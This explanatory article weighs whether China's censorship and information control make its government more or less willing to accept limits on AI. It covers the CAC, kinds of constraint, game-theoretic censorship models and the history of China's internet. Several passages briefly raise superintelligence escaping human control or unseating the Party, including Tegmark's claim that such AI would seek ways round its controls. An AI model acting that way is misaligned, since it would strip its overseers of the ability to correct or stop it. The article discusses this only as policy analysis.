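# Does an authoritarian government's control of information make it more or less willing to accept AI governance constraints?

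## What do "information control" and "AI governance constraints" mean here?

Information control is what a government does to decide which facts and opinions people can publish, find and discuss. It covers censorship, website blocking, propaganda, and secrecy about the government's own conduct. An AI governance constraint is any binding or accepted limit on how people build, release or use AI. Nearly every government controls some information and has adopted some limits on AI, so the open question is whether relying heavily on information control makes a government more or less willing to accept such limits.

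Most of the evidence comes from China. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs the country as a one-party state, its censors run the world's most sophisticated online filtering, and its regulators wrote some of the first binding national rules on AI. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest yearly survey of online freedom from the American monitoring group Freedom House, puts Iran and Myanmar in the bottom group with China. But neither has an AI industry close to the size of China's, so their governments have much less to limit.

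### Information control in China

The form of information control that foreigners usually meet first is the Great Firewall, which blocks websites. All internet traffic between China and the rest of the world passes through state-controlled gateways, where filters stop whatever the authorities have blacklisted. More than 200,000 websites are blocked, according to the UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2026), a briefing for officials who decide asylum claims. The 2024 edition of Freedom House's *China* lists Google's search engine, Wikipedia, Facebook, YouTube and the BBC among them. Tens of millions of people get past the filters with virtual private networks, which disguise where their traffic is going. The authorities ban unlicensed ones and penalise some of the users. Some provinces may be adding their own blocking systems. The 2025 edition of Freedom House's *China*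 describes one in Henan that operates on top of the national system.

Chinese law requires websites and social media platforms to monitor what people post inside the country and to remove banned content. A platform that fails to do so can face fines, suspension or closure, and its staff can face prosecution. In January 2024 regulators announced penalties against Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, and the social platforms Weibo and WeChat, among others, for censoring too little. The guidelines are vague and mostly secret, so companies have to guess what to remove, and removing more is safer.

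Users also guess at what is forbidden and censor themselves. Chinese authorities have required real-name registration for internet services since at least 2012, as Vesteinsson notes, so posts can be traced to the people who wrote them. People also use WeChat for banking, taxis and food orders, so having an account closed is a serious loss. After photographs of a lone protest on a Beijing bridge spread in October 2022, hundreds of users wrote letters of apology to get their accounts back. Self-censorship probably accounts for much of the control over information, though it's hard to measure because there are no deleted posts to count.

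Censorship is incomplete, and the system's operators accept this. Freedom House checked 4,170 Weibo posts containing language related to dissent and found that censors had removed almost a fifth of them and left the rest up. Propaganda makes up for some of what censors miss. Officials tell news sites what to promote and what to play down, and paid commentators steer discussions. A leaked directive from December 2022 instructed state media to present the abrupt end of China's zero-COVID policy, which had followed mass protests, as an orderly decision based on science.

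Secrecy about the state's own conduct gets less attention abroad than China's firewall. In July 2023, censors took down a magazine report of a surge in cremations in Zhejiang province after the lockdowns ended, and the provincial government removed the underlying figures from its website. This secrecy matters for AI because some limits work only if outsiders can find out what a state or company has done.

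### The Cyberspace Administration of China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is behind many of these measures and is also the main regulator of AI. *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces the CAC to an office that the government set up inside the propaganda system in 2011 to manage online content. The CAC took its present English name in 2014. Since a reorganisation in 2018, it has been directly under the Party's Central Committee, as a single institution with both a party name and a state name. It issues rules and fines as a ministry does, but unlike most ministries it publishes no organisation chart, annual budget or yearly report on its disclosures.

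The CAC's remit grew from content to cybersecurity, data and privacy, and then to algorithms. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy as it stood in mid-2026, Sheehan describes the CAC as the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI rules. China's leader, Xi Jinping, used to chair the Party commission above it, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. Sheehan says the CAC regulated chatbots and recommendation algorithms mainly to stop AI from upsetting the existing controls on online content. In the last two years or so, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have widened their attention to include AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and even loss of human control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

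The Chinese officials with the most experience constraining AI learned to do it as censors. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) largely runs registration and testing, though other ministries co-sign the rules and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, has had a coordinating role since 2023.

### Why generated text is harder to police than a post

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to produce new text. In the main stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a passage. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the correct prediction slightly more probable next time.

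When someone types a question, the model calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. The software picks one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", while after "The best way to spend a Sunday is", it is spread across thousands of continuations. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different days, and a small change of wording can produce a very different answer. Developers can train a model further to favour some replies and refuse others. This changes the probabilities but doesn't delete forbidden sentences, because the model mostly doesn't store whole sentences.

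A censor who dislikes a Weibo post can delete it, search for copies and punish the author, because the post exists before most people read it, has an address and a date, and was written by a registered person. A chatbot produces its answer only when a user asks, in wording that may never have occurred before, and the user has read it by the time anyone could delete it. Keyword filters catch names and slogans but miss paraphrase. Developers cannot rule out unwanted answers by testing, since nobody can try every possible question. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes that report's warning that the behaviour of general-purpose models "is often difficult to predict, even for developers".

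Chatbots are easier to control than social media in one respect. A social media censor has to worry about more than a billion internet users, whereas a chatbot censor deals with a limited number of companies, each of which can screen questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. This makes policing providers fairly manageable, even though policing individual answers is hard. Open-weight models remove this advantage because their trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter them without going through a company.

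### Four kinds of constraint

People who argue about whether China "accepts AI regulation" are often talking about different things. It helps to separate four.

A content rule limits what an AI system may say or show. China's Interim Measures, its 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public, for example, require providers to uphold "core socialist values".

Developer duties concern how a company makes or releases a system, regardless of what the system says. China's algorithm registry is an example. Under rules dating from 2021, a company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must tell the government how it trained the algorithm and on which datasets, and must complete a security self-assessment. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. He also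 cites reports that CAC officials at early meetings showed so little understanding of the technical details that company staff resorted to metaphors. The registry began as a tool of information control, but regulators could use the same filing form for other purposes.

The third kind, a capability limit, restricts how powerful an AI system may be, or how fast developers may make it more powerful. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter was not binding, but it would have become a capability limit if a government had turned it into law. Such a limit would require a state to forgo economic and military power that a rival might then acquire, which content rules need not do.

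Verification means checks by an outside party that a state or company is keeping to a constraint. The familiar model is nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency visits declared sites to confirm that no nuclear material is missing. The equivalent for AI might be foreign inspectors reading a data centre's records to see whether a training run had exceeded an agreed size. It matters who the outside party is, because the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) routine inspections of Chinese companies are very little evidence of whether the Chinese state would accept inspection itself.

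A single law can combine different kinds of constraint. India's rules of February 2026 require companies to label AI-generated content prominently, which is a developer duty. They also give platforms three hours to remove anything the authorities flag, and Vesteinsson reports fears that officials will use this requirement to silence journalists and satirists.

Any of the four may or may not bind the state's own use of AI. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) points out that a 2025 White House order against "woke AI" applies only to models that the federal government buys. By contrast, the Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a model that a police force runs for itself. This gap matters in practice. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026)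 cites research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute which found that China is using language models in minority languages to deepen its surveillance of ethnic minorities.

### What counts as evidence of willingness

Statements are the weakest evidence of a government's willingness to accept constraints, because it gives up almost nothing by making them. In July 2025 China joined the other BRICS countries, a bloc of large emerging economies, in calling for AI that respects linguistic and cultural diversity. Given the surveillance that Wang describes, the statement is a poor guide to China's conduct. It has some value because other governments can hold China to it, but it is weak evidence on its own.

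Rules on paper are better evidence, though people disagree about how much better. A common view abroad is that Chinese regulations mean little because the Party can ignore them whenever it likes. Sheehan responds that the specific requirements change what companies build, even if the Party can set them aside. Both views have some merit. Written rules can also set requirements that no one can meet. The CAC's April 2023 draft required the output of generative AI to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan called an unsolved technical problem for systems prone to inventing facts. The final version, three months later, was much less restrictive, so anyone who had read only the draft would have overestimated what the regulator was prepared to insist on.

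Enforcement partly settles that disagreement. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported in October that enforcement had intensified during the year, driven by labelling requirements for AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. Even so, when a government fines companies, the companies bear most of the cost.

The best evidence of willingness is that officials knowingly give up some growth, speed or power to keep a constraint, though this doesn't always reveal their motive. The CAC's treatment of the ride-hailing company DiDi is an example, although it concerned data rather than AI. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange, the CAC opened a security review, and it soon ordered the company's apps out of Chinese app stores. It fined DiDi $1.2 billion a year later, by which time the company had lost half its market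 value. Officials were evidently willing to damage one of the country's leading technology firms, but their reason is less clear. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, and DigiChina suspects that the motive was more political than a matter of data security.

A government's willingness to sacrifice growth for control can also change. China's leaders put heavy pressure on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. By Sheehan's account, they reconsidered the balance between control and growth after ChatGPT showed how far the country trailed the United States in AI.

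A government can also accept some kinds of constraint and refuse others. China wrote detailed content rules and developer duties early. But in September 2024 it did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which ties the technology to human rights and democracy, and it declined to endorse a blueprint for military AI backed by dozens of countries. The United States, like China, stayed out of a later military declaration in early 2026, so such a refusal is not in itself a sign of a censoring state. When Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama compared how well six AI powers' policies protect free expression in AI, China came last, but that finding concerns content rules and doesn't indicate how Beijing would respond to a cap on training or a foreign inspector. A government's willingness may therefore depend on the kind of constraint and on whether it would bind the state itself.

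## Why might a censoring government be more willing to accept limits on AI, or less?

Writers who have asked this about China disagree, mostly over capability limits. Almost everyone expects a censoring state to impose content rules, because these are censorship in a new medium. Whether it would accept a cap on how powerful AI may become is harder to predict. A cap would hold back a technology that could embarrass or even displace the rulers, but it would also deny them the growth, weapons and policing it offers.

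### Reasons to be more willing

Chatbots learn from the kind of text that Chinese censors remove, and they will repeat some of it to anyone who asks unless developers filter the training data or train the model to refuse. In a thread started by a user called DMMF on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk, one reply suggested that China may not want language models to spread if they would upset its censorship, so a slower pace might suit it. Chinese officials voice a version of this fear. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay in September that put deepfakes and influence operations at the top of its list of dangers and left out human extinction.

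A government's wish to censor what AI tells its citizens is a good reason for it to accept content rules, but a fairly weak reason to accept capability limits. A model doesn't need to be very capable to describe the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, since the chatbots of 2023 could already do it. Capping next year's models would leave the existing ones in use. A cap helps the censor only with dangers that grow with capability, such as undetectable fake video or propaganda that thousands of automated accounts adapt to each reader.

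Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, tried to raise a different fear in Beijing during a three-day visit to China at the end of May 2023. He met the foreign minister on 30 May, according to The Washington Times (2023). That July, he told two members of Congress on a live audio broadcast that he had warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could usurp the power of the Communist Party. According to the South China Morning Post, he thought the warning "resonated" because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence".

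Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, tells the story with a stronger ending. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In his version, officials reacted very strongly to Musk, some of them had never considered the possibility, and China brought out its first AI regulations less than a month later. CNBC published this account in December 2024, and Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* reposts the article.

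The dates don't support that ending. The Cyberspace Administration of China published its draft of the Interim Measures in April, before Musk arrived, and the looser final version came out about six weeks after his visit. The measures also weren't China's first rules on AI. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) notes that the duty to report algorithms to the government had applied since 2022. CNBC ran the anecdote without confirmation from the foreign ministry or Tesla.

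The story is decent evidence that Musk gave the warning, but poor evidence that the warning changed any rule. Musk was also not a neutral witness. On the same broadcast he admitted to "some vested interests in China", which TechSpot notes include Tesla's Shanghai factory. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that by July 2026 he was telling the Economist that there was a "good chance" China would lead the world in AI, and that its smaller supply of computing power was what held it back. This suggests he did not think Beijing was about to restrain itself.

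*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) starts from the premise that people are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level, than to knowing how to control it. If that is right, whoever builds AGI first loses power to it, and so does everyone else. Tegmark calls this a suicide race, unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. A government that understood the situation would stop its own companies from building AGI out of self-interest, the same reason governments license medicines and aircraft. Washington and Beijing would need to cooperate only after each had done this, to keep third countries from building AGI.

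Tegmark told CNBC that the Chinese government would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control". On this view, the United States doesn't have to persuade China of anything. Tegmark repeated the argument in July 2026 in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, citing China's recent crackdown on AI companions and its law requiring companies to label AI-generated content. These content rules and developer duties show that Beijing will restrict what companies sell, which hardly anyone disputes, but they provide little evidence about whether it would cap what companies can build.

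Another difficulty with using Tegmark's argument here is that it applies to every government. Musk said that no government wants a machine to unseat it, and Tegmark thinks the United States has the same interest as China. Information control would make a difference only if a censoring government feared losing power more than others do, or could act on that fear more easily.

Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that a censoring government can limit AI more easily. He writes that open societies have no institution able to impose control on AI companies, while China has the Party, which will thwart any threat to its dominance from superintelligent machines. He may be right that China has this capacity, but he also writes that aligning an AI with human beings means, in China, aligning it with the Party. Leaders who believed they could align a superintelligence with the Party would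 have a strong reason to build one.

If China's leaders decided to limit AI capabilities, they would have less to set up than a country that had never licensed an AI system. Chinese regulators already receive filings from AI companies and test their products, and the companies are used to complying. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told The Star that the testing the law requires of OpenAI before a release is "quite different" from what it requires of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. The Party has also shown that it can discipline a powerful firm. According to The Diplomat, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Jack Ma's financial company, Ant Group, and forced it to restructure.

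Censoring governments built their means of control for other purposes, though, and having those means makes limits on AI easier to impose without making a government want them. Singer contrasts China's emphasis on information control and data protection with a new California law that requires companies to plan for an AI that escapes human control or causes many deaths. In December 2024, The Diplomat found Beijing more hands-off about AI development than expected given the stakes, despite its earlier actions against Ant.

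### Reasons to be less willing

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, disagreed with Tegmark in the same CNBC article. She would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities to protect Party rule, because similar predictions about the internet "all proved to be false". She expects China to try to dominate AGI while building "a techno-regulatory apparatus" that limits what AGI may do at home.

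The argument from fear treats having a technology and letting the public use it freely as one decision, but Schaefer's forecast treats them as two. A government that can restrict public use has much less need to give up the technology. Schaefer also doesn't expect China to refuse all limits on AI. She mentions Chinese policymakers who want a United Nations body to govern AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

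The internet may be a poor guide to superintelligence, however, because the systems Tegmark has in mind would themselves look for ways round their controls, which a blocked website doesn't do. He and Schaefer agree that the Party wants to stay in control, but they disagree over whether powerful AI will be controllable. If it will be, a Party that fears losing power has reason to build better filters, but if it won't be, the same fear is a reason to halt AI development. What China does therefore depends on whether its leaders believe AI can be controlled, and censorship doesn't settle that. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival, although jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that it did not call for slowing down.

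A government that polices opinion also has one more use for AI than a government that doesn't. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who took part in the 2023 broadcast with Musk, replied that the Party would more likely use AI to suppress free speech and religion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues more broadly in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that authoritarian rulers could use superintelligence for world conquest and "to enforce total control internally". If Chinese leaders see the same possibility, a capability limit would deny them a better means of watching their own citizens, a loss that a liberal government would not face.

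Censoring governments also want AI for reasons that are less specific to them. *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, describes Xi Jinping as hoping that AI will revive a weak economy and take the army through several stages of technological development at once. The article calls the Party's preoccupation with security a self-imposed straitjacket that it can always loosen. China is also behind in the AI race. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back, and that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, thinks Chinese developers may need to speed up. A democracy in second place would probably feel much the same, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of China's reluctance to censorship.

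China's own record supports the same conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras: light regulation and heavy investment until early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, a looser period of catching up until early 2025, and an unsettled period since. It attributes the changes mainly to the country's technological confidence and economic growth. Censorship was severe in all four eras and hardly varied, so it can't explain why policy changed, although it may still have shaped what kind of rules officials wrote whenever they tightened policy.

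One reply in the forum thread, from someone who had spent almost a decade in China, dismissed Chinese caution as sour grapes. The writer argued that a country nowhere near deploying anything significant gives up nothing by showing restraint, and that a China closer to AGI would talk about leading the world instead. But Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough yet to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, which implies that China might worry more as its AI becomes more capable. China's behavior as it catches up could show which view is right.

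A censoring state has a separate reason to refuse verification because it wants to protect its secrets. Inspectors who can read a company's training records might also see what the state has told it to suppress, or which agencies are its customers. The state could also no longer choose which failures become public. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a post on the same forum, quotes a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which lists China's "censorship of information on accidents" among the things that make an AI catastrophe there more likely. That censorship would make inspections more useful to other countries, but it also gives the government more reason to refuse them.

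### The dictator's dilemma

Free information is only partly bad for an autocrat, although all these arguments assume that it is bad. Repression that protects a ruler also deprives him of information or growth, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma. The economist Ronald Wintrobe used the phrase more narrowly in the 1990s, to mean that the more a ruler represses people, the less he knows about who supports him, because frightened people hide their opinions. Officials hide information from the ruler too. If an official steals the road budget and reports that the roads are fine, and no newspaper may print otherwise, the central government has little means of finding out.

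Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin turned this into a formal model in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). In their model, the dictator needs competent work from officials but can't observe it directly. A free press exposes bad officials so the dictator can punish them, which gives the rest a reason to do better. But citizens read the same reports, learn how badly the country is run, and may unite against the dictator.

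A ruler with oil loses less by silencing the press, because oil money comes in whether or not officials are competent, and can leave the supervision of officials to a secret police. The model therefore predicts less press freedom in oil-rich dictatorships. In *Profit Is Good*, published in The Moscow Times, Sonin summarises evidence from more than 100 countries over 15 years that higher world oil prices generally went with less press freedom where democracy was weak and oil abundant. World oil prices make a sensible test because no country's treatment of its newspapers affects them much.

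The three economists treated press freedom as all or nothing. Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) models a ruler who chooses how much to allow. It shows that, under some conditions, the ruler does best by permitting investigative reporting on low-level officials and adjusting the amount as social tension rises and falls.

Lorentzen had set out the mechanics in a draft five years earlier. In this account, each community does well or badly depending partly on its local official and partly on national conditions that nobody sees directly. Journalists report the bad cases until they reach a ceiling set by the government, when censors stop them. The public therefore sees the smaller of *d*, the true share of communities doing badly, and *c*, the ceiling.

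Suppose there are 100 communities and the censors let the press report on at most 10 that are doing badly. In a good year 8 are doing badly and the press reports all 8. In a terrible year 30 are doing badly and the press reports 10. A reader who counts 10 reports can't tell whether the true number is 10 or 30, so people in a suffering community don't know whether enough others would join a revolt. Local officials still have a reason to behave, because even in the terrible year an official whose community is doing badly has a one in three chance of exposure. The government gets much of the benefit of a free press without showing its opponents how numerous they are, but once the censors step in, the government doesn't know the true number either.

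A ruler prefers this arrangement to a fully free press only if a revolt is a serious risk and the ruler has a lot to lose by falling from power. It works only while reporters keep to local affairs, and it is less attractive to a ruler who has other good ways of catching corrupt officials. The 2014 article adds that media freedom may shrink when more information escapes the state's control, for instance because of the internet. That fits the logic of the ceiling, because if people can count grievances somewhere else, the censor has to stop the newspapers sooner.

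Research on Chinese censors fits the model fairly well. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018), a small survey experiment with about 60 media professionals, found that censors tend to tolerate complaints about the government's performance and block challenges to the Party's leading role. *China's Media Censorship* (Tai, 2014) used 1,403 secret censorship directives and found a compatible pattern, in which the propaganda authorities banned fewer reports over the years and steered more of them. However, *The Taming of Critical Journalism in China* (Tong, 2017) reports that the space for critical reporting has narrowed dramatically since Xi took power in 2012. Under Lorentzen's model, this may be because leaders judged the country to be tenser or found other ways to monitor officials.

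Neither model includes AI, but both help show what a ruler would lose under a capability limit. If AI can search every county government's accounts for signs of theft, it can do part of what a watchdog press used to do, without the results becoming public. A ruler with that tool would be more like the ruler with oil, with less need for free information, and would have more to lose from a cap on AI. That ruler would want candid systems for officials and filtered ones for everyone else, which is close to what Schaefer predicts.

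Censoring governments also have political reasons to want economic growth. Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* models a dictator who stays in power by convincing the public that he is competent, which citizens judge partly by their own living standards. If a limit on AI capabilities slowed the economy, the public might blame the leadership, and censors can't easily mislead people about their own wages. But AI could also hurt wages. The Strategist cites a PwC estimate that AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could displace about 26% of existing Chinese jobs over two decades, which would give the government a reason for caution unrelated to controlling speech.

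### A worked example

A simple inequality helps to show how these considerations combine. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are inventions. Suppose that a government accepts a capability limit if

q(1 − f)P + S > L + E

The left side shows the gains. *P* is the political risk AI output would pose without filters. *f* is the share of that risk that filters already remove, which leaves (1 − f)P, and *q* is the share of the remaining risk that the capability limit would remove. *S* is every other safety gain, including a lower chance of losing control of AI altogether. The right side shows the losses. *L* is the value of the capability given up, and *E* is the harm the government expects from exposing itself to inspectors.

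Let P = 100, q = 0.5, S = 10, L = 30 and E = 5. If filters remove only a fifth of the risk (f = 0.2), the limit brings a gain of 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 + 10 = 50 and a loss of 30 + 5 = 35, so the government accepts it. If filters remove nine tenths (f = 0.9), the gain falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 + 10 = 15 and the government refuses. The decision changes at f = 0.5, where gain and loss are equal. The government fears AI speech just as much in the second case, but filters let it deal with that speech at less sacrifice than the limit would require.

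Changing *f* alone is unrealistic, though, because information control probably raises *P*, *f* and *E* together. It raises *P* because a chatbot's criticism of the government could shock people if the state has hidden the facts from them, but would tell them nothing new if they could read the same criticism in any newspaper. It raises *f* because a state that hides facts employs censors and has companies that obey them, and it raises *E* because such a state has more for an inspector to find. The table below keeps *q*, *S* and *L* as before and varies *P*, *f* and *E*.

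| Government | P | f | E | Gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few controls on information | 20 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 32 | Refuses |
| Moderate controls, poor filters | 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 35 | Accepts |
| Heavy controls, mediocre filters | 300 | 0.6 | 15 | 70 | 45 | Accepts |
| Heavy controls, good filters | 300 | 0.9 | 15 | 25 | 45 | Refuses |

As controls on information tighten down the table, willingness first rises and then falls sharply. With *L* and *S* fixed, tighter control makes a government more willing only if *q* times the increase in (1 − f)P is larger than the increase in *E*. That depends on how well filters work on AI systems and how much a government minds inspection, which must be settled by evidence, not theory. If AI is also valuable as a tool of control, *L* rises too, and the condition becomes harder to meet.

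The other terms matter just as much. If today's chatbots can already produce most of what the censors fear, a cap on future ones removes little of the risk, so *q* is small. In the first example, with poor filters, the government refuses once *q* drops below about 0.31. *L* depends on what rivals do, because much of the value of powerful AI comes from having it when others don't. With good filters and the original numbers, the government would still accept if a matching American limit brought *L* below 10.

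Musk's warning belongs in *S* because censorship would not stop a machine from taking power from the Party. When f = 0.9, the government refuses a cap if S is 10, but would accept one if S rose above 30. A leadership that came to believe Tegmark could therefore accept a cap even if its censorship remained just as effective.

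## How did China handle the same choice with the internet?

China's leaders faced the same choice with the internet, which they badly wanted even though it threatened their control of the news. They let it in during the 1990s and have been adding controls ever since. Nearly all of those controls are content rules or duties on companies, so the history is good evidence of how the government treats these two kinds of constraint. Nobody asked China to cap how powerful the internet could become, so for capability limits the history is only an analogy, and it probably fails in some respects.

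### From 6,000 users to a billion

State scientists in Beijing connected China to the internet on 20 April 1994, over a slow line run by the American company Sprint. The next year China had just over 6,000 users, according to the South China Morning Post, while the United States had about 20 million. With so few users, the government could have limited the internet to laboratories without much complaint.

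China opened the internet to the public but kept control of every international connection. In February 1996, the State Council's *Provisional Management Regulations for the International Connection of Computer Information Networks* required all direct foreign connections to use the post and telecommunications ministry's lines. The decree put four state bodies in charge of the existing networks and required everyone else to register and connect through them. It also banned people from producing or consulting information that disturbed public order. The decree listed "stimulating development" among its principles, and by the end of 1998 China had 2.1 million users, more than three times as many as fourteen months earlier.

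In March 2000, President Clinton predicted that China would fail to control the internet. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (Clinton, 2000), he urged Congress to grant China normal trading status as it prepared to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). He compared cracking down on the internet to trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall". His argument was a version of the dictator's dilemma. Innovation and political empowerment "inevitably go hand in hand" in a knowledge economy, he said, so China's leaders would have to accept either freer citizens or a poorer country.

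China joined the WTO in December 2001. By 2023 it had 1.05 billion internet users, according to the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026). The Party still decided what they could publish. Clinton was right that China's leaders would risk opening up, but he seems to have assumed that censorship works only if almost nothing gets past it.

The Great Firewall has never blocked most of the web. Its name comes from a 1997 article in *Wired*, as one of the article's writers recalls in *China Heritage*. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) dates the system's operation to 2003, under a project of the Ministry of Public Security. In the mid-2010s it blocked 161 of the world's 1,000 most visited sites, but a larger share of the top news sites (9 of 20).

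Inside the firewall, the state made companies responsible for what their users wrote. Google gave up its mainland search engine in 2010, saying it would no longer accept government censorship. According to a news report from that June, reproduced in the blog post *The Internet* (2010), a newly amended secrecy law obliged internet and telecoms firms to help police the web. Yet that same month, a white paper from China's State Council Information Office (2010) credited the internet with an "irreplaceable role" in speeding up economic growth. China then had 384 million users, 29% of the population. Datamation reported that the government wanted at least 45% online within five years, which meant monitoring some 200 million more people.

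Real-name registration followed, but the state was slower to act against virtual private networks (VPNs). When Chen and Yang began their research in late 2015, no Chinese law explicitly regulated VPNs. Officials shut off some of the cheaper services during the annual session of the legislature in March and left them alone for most of the year. Chen and Yang think the government could have disrupted VPNs thoroughly but presumably held back because many businesses needed them. In January 2017 the industry ministry ordered a clean-up of unlicensed VPNs, though companies could still lease approved lines.

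### Which posts the censors delete

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors allowed criticism of the government but removed posts that could encourage collective action. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors reached them, then checked repeatedly which ones had vanished. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. About 13% of all posts disappeared, most within a day.

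A topic's sensitivity predicted surprisingly little about whether censors would delete a post. They deleted 24% of posts on the topics the researchers had marked as most sensitive, and 16% to 17% on the rest. The event that prompted the posts mattered much more. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of posting, traced each to an event, and compared the deletion rate during the burst with the rate for the same topic at other times. The rate rose by 27 percentage points on average when the event involved a protest, a known organiser or the kind of nationalism that had brought people onto the streets before. It fell by 1 point during bursts about government policy and by 4 points during bursts about other news.

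One heavily censored event, a rush to buy iodised salt in Zhejiang province, had nothing to do with politics. It followed a rumour that the salt would protect people from radiation after the Fukushima nuclear accident. On a local site in Wenzhou, censors also deleted posts supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government backed. King and colleagues conclude that the censors were trying to stop people from acting together unless the state directed them, and that they allowed even harsh criticism if it did not threaten to prompt such action.

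Automatic filters could have skewed these results by catching some posts before the software saw them. To avoid this problem, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, ran an experiment in which they opened two accounts on each of 100 sites. Between April and July 2013, they submitted 1,200 posts, some supporting the government and some attacking it. Posts about protests and similar events were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other news. Whether a post supported or attacked the government made no clear difference, even when it named Chinese leaders.

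The researchers also set up a social media site inside China, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to keep it within the rules. The software had automatic review turned off by default but offered many ways to censor. Companies chose which to use, and 66 of the 100 sites in the experiment held back at least some posts for review. The automatic filters were bad at identifying posts about protests, so human censors had to correct them. King and colleagues suspect that the government was promoting competition in censorship technology, perhaps on purpose. A government can control a technology that changes faster than regulators can follow by telling companies what to prevent and letting them choose how.

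These findings fit Lorentzen's model, and King and colleagues agree that criticism of local officials is useful to the central government. But the data come from 2011 and 2013, and critical journalism has become more restricted since then. Neither study could capture what people were too frightened to write, and the 2013 article warns that the government probably cares most about those missing discussions.

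### Inconvenience works better than prohibition

Margaret Roberts, the third member of that team, explains more broadly why such a leaky system works. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), she divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishment, which the state mostly reserves for journalists, activists and people with large followings. Friction makes information slower or harder to reach, as the firewall does. Flooding buries information under other content, and her team estimated that government workers were posting about 448 million distracting comments a year.

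Friction makes information harder to reach without blocking it completely. In surveys, around 3% to 5% of urban residents used VPNs, and only about half of internet users knew that the firewall existed. People who knew they could get round it but didn't mostly said that they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too bothersome, and very few said that they were afraid. In *Molly Roberts on Censored*, an Asia Experts Forum interview, Roberts presents friction as a way out of the dictator's dilemma because it provokes less anger than open repression and lets information keep flowing from the provinces to the centre.

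Chen and Yang tested how much the inconvenience matters by removing it. From December 2015 they followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing, of whom 331 already paid for tools to get round the firewall. They randomly assigned 963 of the others to receive a fast, free VPN for 18 months, and 650 of these also got four months of encouragement to read foreign news. This began with newsletters and ended with quizzes that paid $2.50 for an answer from the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition.

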